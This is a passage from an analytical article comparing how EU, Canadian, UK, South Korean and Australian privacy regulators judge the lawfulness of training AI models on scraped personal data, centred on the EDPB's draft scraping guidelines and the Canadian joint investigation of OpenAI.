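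The statement is less detailed than the scraping statements. The regulators didn't list particular technical measures or invite named companies to respond. They said they aimed to share information about their approaches, including enforcement, which the Paris signatories had not mentioned. They also borrowed the phrase "innovative and privacy-protective AI" from the title of the Paris declaration.

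The 61 signatories include the EDPB and four of the five regulators that signed in Paris. Australia's national regulator did not sign, although Queensland's did. The large number of signatories isn't good evidence of a wider consensus on AI. Creating sexual images of someone without consent can be a crime in many countries, so regulators had little to disagree about. They could all sign this statement and still disagree about whether a developer may train a model on public profiles.

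### The Brussels resolutions

The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) reported that its next annual conference took place in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026, alongside a congress for privacy professionals. Its members adopted resolutions on AI agents, AI in education, and privacy-enhancing technologies (techniques for using data while revealing less about individuals). Other resolutions covered data protection in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing, and the exchange of best practice, as CNIL reported.

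Agents are difficult for privacy regulators because they can choose their own steps towards a goal. Minssen explains in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* how this strains laws that rely on consent and on limits to the purposes for which a company may use data. For example, an agent asked to arrange a family holiday might search old emails for passport numbers, send them to an airline, and remember a child's medical condition for next time. The user agreed to the holiday planning but may not have foreseen any of these steps, and the relatives may not have agreed to anything.

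In the education resolution, the regulators combined the two kinds of joint text. They set out eleven principles for schools, technology providers and public authorities, including putting the child's best interests first, assessing privacy risks, and limiting how long anyone keeps the data. They also made six commitments of their own, which include encouraging each other to develop further guidelines from the resolution, stressing the need for a legal framework for AI in schools, and sharing resources. CNIL, which chairs the working group on digital education, mentions no deadline for any of the six.

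## Do the signatories agree on when scraped data may train AI?

The signatories agree that privacy law applies when a developer trains AI on scraped personal data, but disagree on what makes the training lawful. EU regulators will accept legitimate interest if the developer takes enough precautions. Canadian law requires consent by default, and four Canadian regulators who jointly investigated OpenAI reached three different conclusions about whether it could rely on consent.

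### What the joint texts leave open

The *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* reminds companies that privacy laws determine "whether and to what extent" they may train AI on scraped data or their own users' data. The signatories refer developers to regulators' guidance and to a 2023 Global Privacy Assembly resolution on generative AI, but do not name a lawful basis that developers could use.

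GPA members returned to the subject in Seoul in September 2025 with a resolution on using personal data to pre-train, train and fine-tune AI models. They clearly regard every stage of training as subject to privacy law, but developers still have to find out which legal grounds each country allows.

Those grounds differ by jurisdiction. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six lawful bases. Canada's federal privacy law and those of British Columbia and Alberta require consent unless a specific exception applies, and none of the three has a general exception for legitimate interests. If the concluding statement had endorsed legitimate interest, the Canadian regulator would have recommended a basis that its own law lacks.

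### Legitimate interest in the EU

The most detailed answer is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The EDPB adopted this draft on 7 July 2026 for a public consultation that closed on 30 October, and the final version may differ. The draft covers private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI or reuse a dataset someone else scraped, but not training on a company's own users' data.

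The EDPB thinks scrapers can rarely rely on consent, since they usually can't ask everyone beforehand. People do not consent to scraping by publishing something online, even if the website has no robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages to leave alone.

That leaves legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. Building a chatbot to assist users or a tool to detect fraud can qualify. A company that doesn't yet know how people will use its model should at least explain the model's purpose, including whether it is commercial or scientific.

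The developer must also need the personal data, meaning that no less intrusive method would work equally well. For example, the developer may have to scrape fewer sites or replace real names with placeholders.

Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against people's rights. The EDPB points out that people may censor themselves if they feel watched, and that a developer can't easily delete someone's data from a model after training.

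The answer depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB accepts that people who upload material to an open platform that warns users about scraping can expect developers to use it, but not if the platform blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and tells users that it doesn't allow AI training on their data. The EDPB also tells developers to leave out sites that clearly object in these ways. A developer that gets past a host's defences therefore has a weaker legal case, so those defences can help users even when they fail to stop scraping.

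A company's precautions can determine whether it can rely on legitimate interest. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator can't rely on it because it does nothing to protect the data or limit misuse. Another company could generally rely on it because it builds its text model using only material that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits how much the model can repeat from its training data, discloses its sources and helps people exercise their rights.

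The EDPB is less clear about which precautions count in the balancing test. It says that measures the GDPR already requires don't count as extra mitigation. But it lists excluding certain sensitive sources as a mitigating measure, while also treating it as part of the basic duty to collect no more data than necessary. A developer therefore can't tell whether excluding a patients' forum, for example, would count as mitigation.

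### Notice and sensitive data

The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from another source. If informing each person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the company can publish the information instead. The EDPB illustrates the difference with two cases.

In the first, a developer scrapes social media pages and discussion forums going back 20 years. The data contains no direct identifiers, and the developer cannot contact the thousands or millions of people who may appear in it. A clear notice on the developer's website is enough if it also takes precautions, such as excluding pages that directly identify people.

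In the second case, a developer fine-tunes a model on two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people. The developer should inform each of them, both because of the group's size and because it has their full names and email addresses. The distinction is sensible, although people in the first case will learn about the scraping only if they come across the notice.

The GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. A company needs this exception as well as a lawful basis. This is a serious problem for scrapers, who often can't tell until afterwards whether they have collected sensitive data.

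In 2019, the EU's top court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant when it listed results about a person and that person asked it to check them. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning could limit the prohibition for sensitive data that an AI developer collects unintentionally. The developer's activity would have to resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. The developer would also have to filter out sensitive data, delete any that it finds later, and stop the model from revealing it.

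### Consent in Canada

Canada's federal privacy regulator announced its inquiry into OpenAI on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. The first joint statement on scraping cannot have prompted the inquiry, because it came more than four months later. The regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the inquiry in May 2023. The four published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The findings concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used when the inquiry began.

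All four regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected too much personal data for it. Over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites. OpenAI had removed some sites, such as pornographic ones, but not social media or sites aimed at children. The regulators concluded that the data must have included medical details, political beliefs and information about children, some of it posted by people other than those it described.

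OpenAI argued that it had implied consent because people who post on the open internet expect less privacy and companies have crawled websites for years. It cited an Alberta court ruling that people who post images publicly, without using privacy settings, expect search engines to index them.

The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators rejected the comparison between ChatGPT and a search engine. A search engine helps people find a page, whereas ChatGPT generates new text that may contain false claims about someone. Few people knew about this technology when OpenAI trained the models, and some of the posts were decades old. Someone who had reviewed a product had no reason to expect a company they had never dealt with to train AI on the review. OpenAI also could not generally rely on the legal exception for "publicly available" information, because the regulations define that term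 to cover much less than all the information anyone can read.

The regulators disagreed on whether OpenAI's later improvements solved the problem.

| Regulator | Could OpenAI rely on consent for scraped data? | Outcome on consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada (federal) | Not for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it may rely on implied consent for later models if it greatly reduces the privacy risk | Conditionally resolved |
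| British Columbia | No, because it did not meet the statutory tests for implicit consent | Unresolved |
| Alberta | No, because it did not meet the statutory tests for deemed consent or consent by notice | Unresolved |
| Quebec | OpenAI did not show that people had received the required information or, where necessary, consented | Unresolved |

Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, concluded that OpenAI's existing and promised measures would address his concerns under federal law. His office reasoned partly that people now know more about generative AI and are more likely to expect developers to train it on public data. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because a company can train on people's data before they expect it, become famous for the result, and then cite that fame as a reason they should expect it. But his office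 also required OpenAI to reduce the risk, so familiarity alone would not have been enough.

In British Columbia and Alberta, familiarity doesn't help establish consent. Outside a few special cases such as insurance, a company without a person's express consent can rely on consent only if the person voluntarily provides the information to it for the purpose in question, or if it notifies the person and offers a reasonable chance to refuse. Law professor Teresa Scassa's *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* noted that the two provinces' laws contain no "implied consent" and that OpenAI's safeguards did not meet the laws' tests.

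The two provincial regulators concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for scraped data, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). In the full report, however, they declined to rule on future models or ones they had not examined. Unlike the federal regulator, they can issue binding orders, but here they joined the others in making recommendations and monitoring OpenAI's progress.

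Quebec's regulator was more open to the idea that people can agree to scraping in advance. It said a website's terms might explain clearly enough that others may collect posts to train AI. But OpenAI would have to check the terms of each source and leave out the data if it had doubts.

### OpenAI's filter and promises

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings. Before the regulators published them, it had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic text, the filter found 98% to 99% of the personal information and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of other text. The federal regulator relied heavily on this filter, although OpenAI had refused the regulators access to its systems.

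A filter with a high detection rate can still miss a lot of personal data. If a training set contained 100 million private names and phone numbers (an invented figure), a filter that caught 99% would miss a million. Masking a name may also not hide who someone is, because a post about the only dentist in a small town identifies that dentist without naming them.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* also lists promises OpenAI made with deadlines. OpenAI agreed to publish more about the sources of its training data when the report came out. Within three months, it would warn people using ChatGPT without an account, before their first message, that it may train on their chats. Within six months, it would make the data it gives people on request easier to understand, and test a way to stop ChatGPT from revealing the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives.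 OpenAI must report to the regulators every quarter until it has kept all its promises. None of these measures involves asking people for permission before scraping their posts, so they could not satisfy British Columbia and Alberta.

### A health forum under both systems

Suppose a developer wants to train a medical chatbot and scrapes a public forum where people discuss their illnesses under their own names.

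In the EU, the developer can't rely on the search engine ruling, because it is collecting health data on purpose. The GDPR has another exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. This might cover a woman's post about her own diabetes but not her post about her son's epilepsy, so the developer would have to separate the two. It would still need to pass the balancing test, which is much harder if the forum blocks scrapers.

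In Canada, the federal regulator would probably require express consent because the data is sensitive. Masking the names would help, but the regulator accepted implied consent for OpenAI's later models on the understanding that private people's data would be a small part of the training set, and here it would be most of the set. In British Columbia and Alberta, the developer would have to notify the members and let them refuse, because they gave their stories to the forum and not to the developer. In Quebec, the developer would have to check what the forum had told its members and whether they had agreed.

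Suppose the developer scrapes thousands of ordinary websites and picks up a gardening forum post in which someone mentions their arthritis. The EDPB could tolerate this if the developer had tried to filter out health data and deleted the post once it noticed. The federal Canadian regulator might accept it too if the filter were good enough. But under the laws of British Columbia and Alberta, the developer would need consent even for the gardening tips if they counted as personal information. The main division is therefore between regulators whose laws allow safeguards to make up for a lack of permission and those whose laws don't, with Canadian regulators on both sides.

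The regulators appear to have drawn little on the joint texts in developing these positions. The EDPB's draft cites neither the scraping statements nor the Paris declaration, though a footnote refers to the 2026 statement on AI imagery. The Canadian regulators' overview doesn't mention the scraping statements or the declaration either. Their full report cites the EDPB's earlier work on ChatGPT and AI models.

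### The UK, Australia and South Korea

In December 2024, the UK regulator took a similar view to the EDPB. It considered legitimate interest the only lawful basis for training generative AI on scraped personal data, and expected developers to show that they met the conditions for relying on it.

South Korea's regulator also accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for using public data, in guidance from July 2024. The country's new exception for AI development covers only lawfully collected data, so developers who scrape will still have to show that the scraping was lawful.

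Of the five regulators that signed in Paris, only Australia's cannot apply legitimate interest as a lawful basis, because Australian privacy law has no list of lawful bases. In October 2024, the Australian regulator warned developers not to assume they may train AI on data just because it is public, and said they generally need consent for sensitive information.

### Can large-scale scraping meet the EU's conditions?

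A developer might object that what the EDPB asks is impossible. OpenAI made a similar argument in Canada, saying that models need large amounts of informal conversation to learn how people use language, that nobody can fully anonymise such data without making the models much less useful, and that it couldn't identify and notify everyone who appears in it. Solove and Hartzog accept that scraping is hard to reconcile with privacy law, but they conclude that scraping has to change because it violates nearly all of the law's key principles.

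The EDPB concedes many of the practical difficulties, including that developers may struggle to determine what personal data they have collected and that some sensitive data will probably get through their filters. In its view, the GDPR doesn't prohibit training on large volumes of data, but developers must decide before they start what they need and what they can exclude, and then do what is feasible. It therefore accepts a public notice when individual notices would take disproportionate effort, and expects developers to adopt better filters as they become available.

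OpenAI's filter partly supports this answer. OpenAI maintained that there was no less intrusive way to develop highly capable models, but it also said that its new tools greatly reduced the privacy risks. The Canadian regulators took the tools as proof that OpenAI could have trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less intrusively at a comparable cost. That conclusion goes too far, since a tool that exists in 2026 may not have been feasible in 2022. But the tools do show that what counts as impossible can change within a few years, especially under pressure from a regulator.

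The EDPB's argument is weakest on sensitive data. A search engine can remove a link when someone complains, but a developer can't easily remove a fact from a trained model, as the EDPB acknowledges. The developer can only try to stop the model from repeating it. The Canadian regulators also found that early ChatGPT differed fundamentally from a search engine, and if an EU court agreed, developers might lose the benefit of the 2019 ruling. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a firmer basis in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would confirm in the GDPR that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI, and add an exception for sensitive data that remains in a dataset despite efforts to keep it out. The EDPB wrote its draft under the existing law.
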